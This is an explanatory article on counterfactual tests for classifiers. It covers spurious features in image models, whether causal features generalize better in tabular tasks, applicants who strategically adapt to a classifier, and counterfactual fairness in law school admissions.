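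They use an image editor that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black", and has a setting for how strictly to follow them. Raising this setting in small steps produces a series of images. If $I_x$ is the image at step $x$ and $F$ is the classifier's output, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}[|\nabla_X|]=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}|\nabla_x F(I_x)|,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of steps and the program estimates each gradient from the outputs at neighbouring steps. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

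The score ignores direction, so an output that fluctuates erratically can score highly. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. If the output follows the fur colour, neighbouring steps give similar outputs, so shuffling makes the jumps between steps much larger.

The test used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. According to an earlier version of the paper, each was 91% to 94% accurate on photographs like those it had learned from. The two biased networks dropped to 46% and 48% when the colours were reversed.

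When Penzel and Denzler darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, both biased networks changed their answers, in opposite directions. The unbiased network still answered "dog", although its output moved towards "cat". Its score for this dog was 0.0099, almost the same as the biased networks' 0.0109 and 0.0110, so only the changed answers clearly distinguished the biased networks from the unbiased one. Across all the dark cats in the test set, the scores were further apart, at 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

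Darkening the background behind the dog flipped no answers, and the scores were 0.0006 or less. All three responses were still statistically significant in the shuffling test, which shows whether a response is systematic, not whether it is large enough to matter.

Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and heatmap methods predict which edits would change the classifier's answer. For the biased networks, their score was right 82% to 84% of the time, and no heatmap method exceeded 68%. The comparison favors their score because it already uses the classifier's outputs on the edited images.

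### Coloured patches on skin lesions

Some photographs of harmless moles contain colourful patches that do not appear in photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Penzel and Denzler trained four kinds of network on data in which half the moles had such patches, and again on data without any. They blended patches into ten melanoma photographs that the networks had classified correctly, using five patches per photograph and gradually making each patch more opaque.

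| Network | Score after training without patches | Score after training with patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

As the patch became more visible, the biased ResNet18's average output crossed from "melanoma" to "mole". In a clinic, that mistake could delay cancer treatment.

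This result is easier to interpret than the fur experiment's because the testers know exactly which pixels they changed. A patch might hide part of the lesion, but the same altered photographs barely changed the outputs of networks trained without patches. However, ten photographs are too few to estimate how often the biased networks would make this mistake.

A classifier's reliance on a feature can also vary within one training run. Penzel and Denzler turned one young person's hair grey in a photograph and tested how networks that classify faces as young or old responded after each of 100 passes through the training data. One network classified the original photograph correctly every time, but its response to grey hair rose and fell sharply, even late in training. Stopping the same run a little earlier could therefore give a classifier that reacts differently to grey hair in this photograph,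 so underspecification does not come only from the random seed.

### Two accurate classifiers of eyeglasses

All of these tests start with a suspected feature. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) instead describes a program, Detect, that searches for features automatically. Detect uses StyleGAN, which generates artificial faces and has 9,088 internal settings called channels. Many channels control a recognisable attribute, such as eyebrow height or lighting.

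Detect generates a face and calculates which channels most influence the classifier's output. It changes these channels one at a time and keeps the ones that reduce the raw score for the predicted class by more than 40%. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then compares the original face with each changed version. Detect counts a channel as relevant to the task if changing it affected the glasses, and as spurious if it didn't.

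Chen and colleagues applied this to two classifiers that decide whether a person is wearing glasses. A ResNet50 with all its layers trained for the task was 99.70% accurate. SWAG ViT, a larger pretrained network with only its last layers trained for it, was 99.17% accurate. Of the influential changes that Detect found and kept for analysis, 79% (329 of 415) affected the glasses for ResNet50, but only 33% (55 of 168) did for SWAG ViT.

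The spurious features differed too. For ResNet50 they included eyebrow height and clothing, and for SWAG ViT face width, lighting and exposure.

The exact proportions are less reliable. Detect chooses different channels for each classifier, so the two classifiers did not receive the same edits. Chen and colleagues also report the share of channels that were relevant, 65% for ResNet50 and 41% for SWAG ViT. But for SWAG ViT they count 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels out of only 60, which suggests that many channels received both labels. The same channel can evidently change the glasses in one face and something else in another.

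They then retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of real photographs and generated faces. Accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on new generated faces and stayed at 99.7% on real photographs. The improvement might be limited to images from this generator. A broader study, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), compared several ways to correct classifiers that had learned shortcuts. A method that adds counterfactual images to the training data improved performance most consistently.

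### When an edit changes too much

The main objection to all these tests is that the classifier may be reacting to something other than the named feature. When Penzel and Denzler prompted the image editor to darken only the background, it sometimes darkened the animal instead, and in one case it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple program that darkens pixels near the edges of the photograph. Even then, the unbiased network misclassified some dogs as cats at the strongest settings, perhaps because the darkening reached the animals.

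The risk is greater when the classifier under test also guides the edit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a single edit guided by a biased face classifier changed hair colour, gender and makeup. An edit can also change a classifier's output by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. The same pattern can affect several classifiers, so checking the edited image with a second one may not reveal it.

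Testers have several checks, and each one catches only some of these problems.

As a control, DeGrave and colleagues pasted random patches into the images and found that the classifiers did not react equally to every pasted rectangle. But a random patch rarely has the sharp edges of a printed letter. A good control would alter the image in the same way as the real edit, for example by replacing one marker with another of the same style.

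**Measuring where the image changed.** *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) edits objects that vision-language models mention when they explain their answers. A program outlines the object and accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. It retries failed edits once, about a fifth of which then pass, and discards the rest. This check rejects edits that redraw the whole scene, but it still allows a lot of unwanted change outside the outline and doesn't test whether the change inside was the right one.

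**Review by people or models.** Penzel and Denzler discovered the failed backgrounds by inspecting the edited images themselves. Chen and colleagues found high agreement between their vision-language model's judgments and those of human annotators. Reviewers can spot a missing ear or a changed face, but not a faint pattern. Detect also ignores small side effects by design, so an edit that removes the glasses and slightly alters the eyebrows counts as a change to the glasses.

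Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, built a smile classifier with a known bias by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to the output of an ordinary smile classifier. They edited a face to lower the smile score and divided the resulting change in the eyebrow score by the change in the smile score. The ratio was 0.97 for the biased classifier and 0.01 for the ordinary one.

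That last check is the most convincing of the four when an unbiased classifier receives the same edited images, as in the fur and pacemaker experiments. If the edits left a trace that affected every classifier, the unbiased one would react too. The biased classifier could still be more sensitive to the trace. All of these biases were also strong and deliberately planted, so detecting them is little evidence that the tests would find a weak bias that nobody planted.

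### Blurring cells in tissue images

Segmentation models label each pixel instead of the whole image. *Measuring What Matters* (Thomas, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that outline cell nuclei in microscope images of tissue, and proposes a Causal Reliance Score. The score compares how much a model's accuracy depends on the cells with how much it depends on the background.

They test each model on three versions of an image from an unfamiliar dataset: the raw image, a reference version with an adjusted background, and the reference version with blurred cells. Accuracy is the Dice score $D$, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. With averages over all images, the score is

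$$\text{CRS}=\frac{D_{\text{reference}}-D_{\text{blurred}}}{D_{\text{reference}}-D_{\text{raw}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

For a model trained only on labelled images, Dice was 0.023 on the raw images, 0.898 on the reference images and 0.892 after blurring. The score is therefore (0.898 − 0.892) / (0.898 − 0.023), or about 0.007. Two models that first learned from unlabelled images scored 0.003 and 0.005.

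A good score is hard to define. Thomas and colleagues treat lower as better because the model is more stable under blurring, but a model that ignored the cells would score zero. The score also depends heavily on the denominator. The model with the lowest score had a Dice of 0.249 on raw images and 0.937 on reference images. If its Dice on raw images rose to 0.900 and nothing else changed, its score would be almost 19 times as high, which would count as worse.

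Thomas and colleagues describe blurring as a way to probe the model's behaviour, not as an intervention derived from an identified causal model, and they acknowledge that the score depends on the changes they chose. Blurring the cells barely reduced accuracy here, but a stronger blur might have given quite different scores.

### Testing labelled images without editing them

Some researchers avoid edits and look for statistical dependence in ordinary images. An accurate classifier's output correlates with any feature that goes with the label, as with the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues, so the usual remedy is to compare only images with the same correct label. If $X$ is the feature, $\hat Y$ the output and $Y$ the label, the test asks whether the data are compatible with

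$$X \perp\!\!\!\perp \hat Y \mid Y,$$

which means that among images with the same label, the feature gives no information about the output.

Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, tested two models that judge from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. Both models' outputs depended on the diameter of the cauliflower's head, as they should, but only one model's output also depended on the date of the photograph.

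A test without editing needs no artificial images and can cover features that an image editor can't change on their own, such as the date of a photograph. But the date is not visible, so the model must have detected it through something else, such as the light that day. Penzel and colleagues found that date and brightness were closely related, and their test does not show what would happen if only one of them changed.

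Cohen and colleagues show that correlation can be a poor guide to which features a classifier relies on. In their face data, being male and having a big nose often went together, both in the labels and in the classifiers' predictions. Yet when they edited faces to change one of these predictions, the other hardly changed. Smiles and pointed noses were only weakly correlated, but their predictions changed strongly together when faces were edited.

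The choice of statistical test also matters, because no test of this kind is reliable for all data. In the earlier version of their paper, Penzel and Denzler applied three such tests to their cat and dog networks. One test indicated that all three networks used both fur colour and background, and another indicated that none used either. By majority vote across the tests, all three networks used fur colour, and only the two biased ones used the background.

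The edits had given almost the opposite result for the background, with the biased networks responding least. One possible explanation is that dark animals appear more often in dark surroundings. The output of a network that relies on fur colour would then vary with the background, even among photographs of the same species, although the network did not use the background itself.

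## Income and voting predictions: whether non-causal features make a classifier fragile

The networks that had learned to use a pacemaker or an animal's fur colour did badly once researchers broke the link between that feature and the label. Many researchers expect the same of any classifier that relies on spurious features. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this as a theorem. Ordinary training only reduces the average error on the training data, so the classifier will use any correlation that holds there and will fail in populations where that correlation does not hold. A predictor that uses only the stable causes of the outcome has the lowest possible worst-case error, however the populations differ.

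The worst case covers every possible change, including complete reversals. Most real changes are milder, and the spurious feature may still be worth using when they occur.

### The break-even point

Suppose a core feature matches the label 90% of the time and a spurious feature matches it 95% of the time. A classifier that follows only the core feature is then 90% accurate, and one that follows only the spurious feature is 95% accurate. In a new population, the core feature still matches the label 90% of the time, but the spurious feature's match rate may be different.

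| Match rate of the spurious feature | Accuracy using the spurious feature | Accuracy using the core feature | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (training population) | 95% | 90% | +5 |
| 92% | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | −20 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | −40 |

Relying on the spurious feature is better until its match rate falls below 90%. At 50%, where the feature carries no information, relying on it is 40 points worse.

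Giving a classifier both features would not change this. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the features err independently. The probability that the spurious feature is right and the core one is wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, while the probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The most accurate classifier in the training population therefore follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree, so its predictions don't depend on the core feature.

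A column test on this classifier gives the same result in every row of the table. Switching the spurious feature always flips the decision, whether or not that feature is useful in the new population.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out more exactly what a classifier gains by ignoring a feature. Let $Z$ be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict a reviewer's star rating from the review. Write $X(z)$ for the text the reviewer would have written if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ requires a predictor $f$ to give every version of the text the same output:

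$$f(X(z))=f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

An invariant classifier has a flip rate of zero over all possible counterfactual pairs. Nobody can observe both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a pattern that an invariant classifier must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

A star rating causes the text, because reviewers write to explain their opinion. Suppose fans of romantic comedies give generous ratings to all films. An invariant predictor will then still predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average, since they really do get higher ratings. But among films with the same rating, its predictions should not vary with genre:

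$$f(X)\perp\!\!\!\perp Z\mid Y.$$

The direction is reversed when the task is to predict whether shoppers will vote a product review "helpful", because they vote after reading it. Let $Z$ now be how positive the review is, and suppose that book reviews are more positive than others and that people who buy books also vote "helpful" more readily. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect, so its predictions should be distributed in the same way for positive and negative reviews:

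$$f(X)\perp\!\!\!\perp Z.$$

Comparing only reviews with the same label would be a mistake here. If a badly written review was voted helpful, it was probably about a book, and so was probably positive. Among helpful reviews, even an invariant predictor's output would therefore correlate with sentiment.

If $Z$ is race or sex, the first pattern is equalized odds and the second is demographic parity. A counterfactually fair classifier must therefore satisfy one or the other, depending on how the data arose. If the correlation comes from how the data were selected rather than from a common cause such as product type, the first pattern can apply even when the text causes the label.

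Neither pattern proves invariance, because changes in individual predictions can cancel out, as they do in a net gap.

### What invariance guarantees

The guarantee covers new populations with the same causal structure and the same share of each label, but a different non-causal correlation between $Z$ and the label. In such a population, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected error in training still has the lowest expected error of any invariant predictor. When the text causes the label, Veitch and colleagues need further assumptions, including that the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ would be enough to predict the label if the non-causal correlation were absent.

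The invariant predictor can still do worse than others. In the break-even example, the classifier that follows the core feature is the best invariant one in every row, but a non-invariant classifier beats it in the first two. Under stricter conditions, the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance. Those conditions can fail because invariance excludes everything that $Z$ affects, even if it is useful in every population. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful.

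To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They arranged the data so that 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones counted as helpful. In the most extreme test set, these shares were 80% and 20%, and the ordinary classifier did worse than chance. Classifiers trained with a penalty for departing from the right pattern lost less accuracy when the shares changed, but were slightly less accurate on in-distribution data.

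The penalty had to match the causal direction. In a task where the label caused the text, penalising the wrong pattern made the classifier more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives. In MNLI, annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. With negation words as $Z$, the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group that the classifier handled worst, while the other penalty did not improve it.

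These results support the theory, but the researchers chose how far to shift the correlation in the reviews. A classifier that used only sentiment would have fallen from 70% accuracy to 20%, well past any break-even point. The experiment doesn't show how often real populations differ this much.

### Sixteen tasks with real changes of population

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied changes between training and test data that were not designed to break a particular correlation. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people or institutions and tested them on others.

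They sorted the features using published research and, for intensive care, the advice of a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, or that both affect it and are affected by it. "Causal" here refers to causes in the world, not to what a model relies on.

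| | Income | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An employed adult earns at least $56,000 | A person voted in a US presidential election |
| Region kept for testing | New England | The South |
| Number of records | 1,664,500 | 8,280 |
| Causal features | 4: age, sex, race, place of birth | 8, including age and voter registration |
| Added in the wider set | 11, such as education and occupation | 28, such as interest in the election |
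| Remaining features | 8, such as marital status and health insurance through an employer | 18, such as opinions on abortion and gun control |

In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new population, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Models with the wider set of causal features came next, and those with the narrow set came last. Models with every feature also generally lost no more accuracy in the new population than models with only causal features, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. The one exception was hospital mortality, where the causal models lost less only because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

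The narrow set is a weak baseline because age, sex, race and place of birth are poor predictors of income without education or occupation. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. The wider set is a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, models with non-causal features had a drop in accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of models using the wider set. The safest reading is that adding non-causal features did not make these models more fragile, and often made them more accurate.

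Some of those features clearly helped in the new region. Removing marital status made income predictions less accurate in New England, and removing opinions on subjects such as abortion made voting predictions less accurate in the South. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such opinions may identify groups with a stronger or weaker sense of civic duty, and that similar groups exist in every region.

In five tasks, the data included features that the outcome probably causes, such as enrolment in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Adding these features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks. On their own, however, they predicted no better than a constant guess in the original population, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

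Nastl and Hardt also tried five training methods that look for relationships shared by several training populations, on the eight tasks with enough data. None did better than a standard model with the wider causal set. They then drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Every subset that did so left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

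*CAFE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for causal information, using US census data like those in the income task. Its program, which builds new features from approximate causal structure, kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when the state or year changed. In two of three such changes, a competing method based on correlations did worse than the original features. This is evidence that building features from correlations can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that a developer should delete the non-causal features already in the data.

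### When the causal features are the unstable ones

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these results do not contradict causal theory, because the tasks do not meet its assumptions. The theory relies on the relationship between an outcome and its causes staying the same when the population changes. They examined three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models, including income and voting, and found that many features labelled causal were among those whose relationship to the outcome had changed most.

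In the income data, place of birth and race were among the features that changed a lot. Many non-causal features in the three tasks changed little or not at all, so models that used them had reliable information that the causal models lacked.

One possible reason is that Nastl and Hardt labelled some features wrongly. Another is that the data omit other causes of the outcome. For instance, if people born in a certain state tend to move to New England for well-paid jobs, place of birth will predict income differently there, even if its effect on income is the same everywhere. Causes can also work differently in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

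To show when a causal model should win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

$$y=ax+s\,b^{\top}r+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a list of non-causal features, and the noise has variance 1. The training data had $s=1$. When $s$ was also 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won. When $s$ was −1, so that the relationship with $r$ was reversed, the model with only $x$ won.

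The break-even point lies between the two. Suppose $x$ and $r$ are independent and average zero, the models have learned their coefficients exactly, and $V$ is the variance of $b^{\top}r$. The average squared errors are then

$$\text{all features: } 1+(1-s)^2V, \qquad \text{only } x\text{: } 1+s^2V.$$

The model with all features is better as long as $s$ is above one half, so it stays better even if the non-causal relationship loses almost half its strength.

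The simulation shows more about stability than about causation. Both $x$ and $r$ enter the equation for $y$ in the same way, but only the effect of $r$ changes. If the effect of $x$ had changed instead, a model that used only $x$ would have been the fragile one.

Machlanski and colleagues also criticise the original study for not checking whether features were stable before selecting them. A developer can check whether a feature's relationship to income is stable across the eight training regions, but the relationship may still differ in New England, and the developer cannot check that without knowing incomes there.

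### From exposure to a forecast

A developer can use a counterfactual test to find which changes in the data could make a model less accurate. If changing marital status never alters the model's output, a change in the link between marriage and income can't cause errors through that feature. If the output does change, the harm depends on whether and how much the link weakens.

In the break-even example, suppose the spurious feature's match rate will either stay at 95% or fall to 50%, and let $p$ be the probability that it falls. Relying on the spurious feature gives an expected accuracy of $0.95-0.45p$, compared with 0.90 for the core feature, so the spurious feature is the better choice if $p$ is below about 11%. A hospital that cares more about avoiding a collapse in accuracy than about average accuracy should require a smaller $p$.

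Knowing how the data arose sometimes makes $p$ easy to judge. Nastl and Hardt recall a 1990s model that predicted pneumonia deaths, to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death, so asthma looked like a sign of low risk in the records. A column test could show that a model relies on asthma in this way, but someone also has to notice that sending these patients home would remove the treatment that had protected them.

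### Applicants who respond to the classifier

A correlation is also likely to break when people can benefit from breaking it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study a bank whose applicants know how its classifier works. A rejected applicant will change some features if doing so leads to approval and the loan is worth the effort to them.

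In their example, income affects whether someone repays a loan, while education only correlates with repayment because both depend on socioeconomic background. An applicant who raises their income becomes more likely to repay, but one who only obtains another qualification may get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it, which Góis and colleagues call gaming.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors once applicants have adapted to it. Suppose people repay if their income plus family support is at least $40,000. The support is either zero or $10,000, and the bank can't see it, so the bank can't tell whether someone who earns between $30,000 and $40,000 will repay. If the bank requires an income of $40,000 and applicants can raise theirs by at least $10,000, everyone in that range reaches $40,000 and repays. Those who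 still fall short would not have repaid even with family support. If applicants can add only $5,000, the bank wrongly rejects people who have family support and earn between $30,000 and $35,000.

The result requires an income level at which everyone repays and which applicants can reach from anywhere in the ambiguous range. Without such a level, a causal classifier's expected loss after people adapt is still bounded, though the classifier does not use the information education carries about family background. If a classifier also uses education, its expected loss has no bound, because applicants can change what education predicts. The theorem measures loss as cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, so the missing bound is on this loss and not on the error rate.

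In simulations with one causal and one spurious feature, the best classifier gave less weight to the spurious feature as applicants became able to change their features more, and eventually gave it none. These simulations assume that the bank knows which feature is causal, which is harder to know in practice. For example, Nastl and Hardt count education as arguably causal for income.

For this bank, a column test that raises education and leaves income alone makes the same change as an applicant who games the classifier. The altered records may be rare in past data, but the classifier gives people a reason to produce them. But nobody gets a loan by changing their answers to the census or election surveys, so the stability of marital status in those data is weak evidence that it would remain stable if a lender started to reward it.

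Under the assumptions of Góis and colleagues, a bank that anticipates gaming approves fewer people and leaves applicants worse off on average if they care only about getting the loan. Applicants can be better off if defaulting later would harm them enough, for example because they would lose their home.

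## Law school admissions: what should change when race changes

Most of the tests so far changed one feature and left the rest of the input alone. If the feature is race, it is less clear that the rest should stay the same, because race may have affected which schools a person attended and what grades they received. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, developed a whole-record test that allows for such effects and tried it on data from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, college grades, entrance exam (LSAT) score and average first-year law school grade. A school could use such data to predict how well an applicant will do in the first year.

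Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the rest of the record, and $U$ the background factors that $A$ does not affect, such as ability. Write $\hat Y(a')$ for the prediction a person would get if $A$ were $a'$, with $U$ unchanged and everything that depends on $A$ recomputed. For someone whose actual attribute is $a$ and whose record is $x$, the definition requires

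$$\Pr\big[\hat Y(a')=y \,\big|\, a,x\big]=\Pr\big[\hat Y(a)=y \,\big|\, a,x\big]$$

whatever the prediction $y$ and the alternative value $a'$. Both sides refer to the same person, so the definition does not compare two people who happen to have the same grades. It closely resembles counterfactual invariance, with race or sex as the feature that should not influence the prediction.

### Three steps for one applicant

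Suppose college grades equal ability in one group, but discrimination lowers them by 0.4 in another. Then $G=U-0.4A$, where $G$ is the grade and $A$ is 1 for members of the penalised group. A school predicts the first-year grade as $1.2+0.5G$ and doesn't use race. For an applicant from the penalised group with a college grade of 3.0, the counterfactual takes the same three steps as in the sprinkler example:

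1. Infer ability from the actual record: 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4.
2. Set $A$ to 0 and keep ability at 3.4.
3. Recompute the college grade, which becomes 3.4, and then the prediction, which rises from 2.7 to 2.9.

With real data, a record rarely reveals ability exactly, so the first step gives a range of likely values, and the other two steps apply to each value.

A column test on the same applicant changes the race field and leaves the grade at 3.0. The prediction stays at 2.7 because the predictor doesn't use that field. Race therefore has no direct effect on the prediction, though its total effect is 0.2.

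The school could remove the total effect by adding the missing 0.4 back to the grades of the penalised group, which means predicting $1.2+0.5(G+0.4A)$.

| Predictor | Actual record | Race field changed, grade kept | Race changed, grade recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Grades corrected for race | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Each predictor passes one test and fails the other. The corrected predictor must take the applicant's race as an input to cancel the effect of race on grades.

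Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but don't have more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race avoids this, so leaving race out makes the prices unfair.

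### The cost in accuracy

For the law school data, Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex affected LSAT scores, college grades and first-year grades. They therefore could not use any of the recorded features directly, and built two predictors from inferred quantities instead.

"Fair K" assumes that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, affects all three results and does not depend on race or sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that alone. "Fair Add" makes stronger assumptions. It treats each grade or score as an effect of race and sex plus a remainder, which is how far the student is above or below what race and sex alone would predict. It then predicts from the remainders.

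| Model | What it predicts from | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | college grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race-blind | college grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | remainders of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the full model's and 3% higher than the race-blind model's. These gaps may overstate the loss of accuracy, because error is measured against actual first-year grades. Kusner and colleagues believe that these grades are biased too, in which case a model that reproduces the bias looks more accurate.

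They also checked whether the full and race-blind models were counterfactually fair. They generated artificial records from the fitted knowledge model, once with each student's actual race and once with a different one. Both models' predictions shifted, though the race-blind model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted model sex hardly affected college grades or LSAT scores. So if the knowledge model is right, leaving out race is not enough to make predictions counterfactually fair. The check can't establish that the knowledge model is right, because the artificial records come from it.

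*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a less demanding way to achieve fairness, which is to adjust the predictions of an existing model. On the Black and white students in the law school data, this method's error was 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K in the same experiment. But it also infers each student's ability from an assumed causal model, and bias may persist if the inferred ability still depends on race.

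### Unequal treatment, unequal effect and justification

The column test corresponds to unequal treatment, or disparate treatment in US law, because it checks whether the decision would have been different if only the person's race had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 employment case in which the Supreme Court described such a test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The statute in that case also prohibits decisions in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several.

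By this standard, the grades-only predictor is fair, but the corrected one is unfair because it gives two applicants with the same grades different predictions based on race. A US law school that used the corrected predictor would take a legal risk. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe the Supreme Court's ruling against Harvard as the end of affirmative action, though they expect further court battles over exactly what it prohibits.

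Recomputing the grades tests for unequal effect. The grades-only predictor does not use race as an input, but it passes on the earlier penalty of 0.4. Disparate impact law is similar, but it starts from a difference in outcomes between groups, which can exist even if race did not cause it.

A practice with an unequal effect may still be justified, as the use of income might be for the hypothetical lender. Here the justification could depend on what causes the 0.4 difference in grades. If college teachers mark one group too harshly, the grades understate what its members can do, and the law school has a weak case for using those grades unadjusted. If worse schools left these applicants less prepared, their lower grades may correctly predict lower grades in law school, and the law school could argue that it needs this information.

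Accuracy does not make a prediction counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of borrowers who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. In that case, even a perfect prediction of who will default is counterfactually unfair.

They do offer a weaker version that can allow it. The tester decides which causal paths from the attribute to the outcome are unfair, and keeps features off those paths at their actual values. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the overall gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Kusner and colleagues regard the choice of department as the applicant's own, so they accept the rejections that follow from it.

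If a law school also decides that the path through college grades is fair, the applicant's grade stays at 3.0 in the counterfactual, and the grades-only predictor passes, as it does in the column test.

### Different causal graphs for the same data

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The example above has an arrow from race to grades. Suppose instead that the race of an applicant's parents affects both the applicant's race and, through where the family could live, the applicant's schooling. If there is no arrow from the applicant's own race to grades, then changing the applicant's race leaves the grade at 3.0 and the prediction at 2.7, so the grades-only predictor is counterfactually fair. Data on applicants' race and grades can't show which graph is right, since both imply the same gap of 0.4.

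Kusner and colleagues anticipate this case and recommend also protecting the causes of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race. The grades-only predictor then counts as unfair again. But this helps only if the tester knows those causes, and it is less obvious that a school should protect a cause such as the region a family comes from.

People who agree on the graph can still disagree about what grade an individual would have had in the other group. Suppose the average grade is 3.0 in one group and 2.6 in the penalised group, with grades spread symmetrically around each average. Under the equation $G=U-0.4A$, someone 0.4 above the average in one group would also be 0.4 above it in the other. A different equation that fits the data equally well could put that person 0.4 below the other group's average. An applicant from the penalised group with a grade of 3.0 would then have had 2.6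 instead of 3.4, and the corrected predictor, which passed under the first equation, would fail. Hardly anyone would believe the second equation, but as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many equations fit any set of observations, and even experiments on every variable would not generally settle the choice.

One way to deal with this is to train a predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models at once. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) did this on two real datasets in *When Worlds Collide*. Exact fairness under every model is often impossible. If a model has an arrow from race to grades, the predictor has to give the penalised group an extra 0.4, but if it has no such arrow, the predictor has to treat equal grades equally. No predictor whose output rises with grades can do both. Training on several models also protects only against mistakes covered by the models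 someone thought to include.

### Whether race can change on its own

Some critics reject the question itself. Statisticians have long pointed out that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a decision, and that by then race has already influenced much of the person's life. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) considers this practical difficulty less important than the mistaken idea of race on which the question is based.

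On the constructivist view, racial categories come from a history that includes slavery, segregation and immigration law, not from biology, and this history gives skin colour its social meaning. Anyone who imagines changing a person's race and nothing else has to reduce race to outward signs such as skin colour. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this reduction also misses why discrimination is wrong. An official who dislikes freckles may be irrational or unkind, but society has no special reason to eliminate that dislike, because freckles don't mark a group that institutions have kept at a disadvantage.

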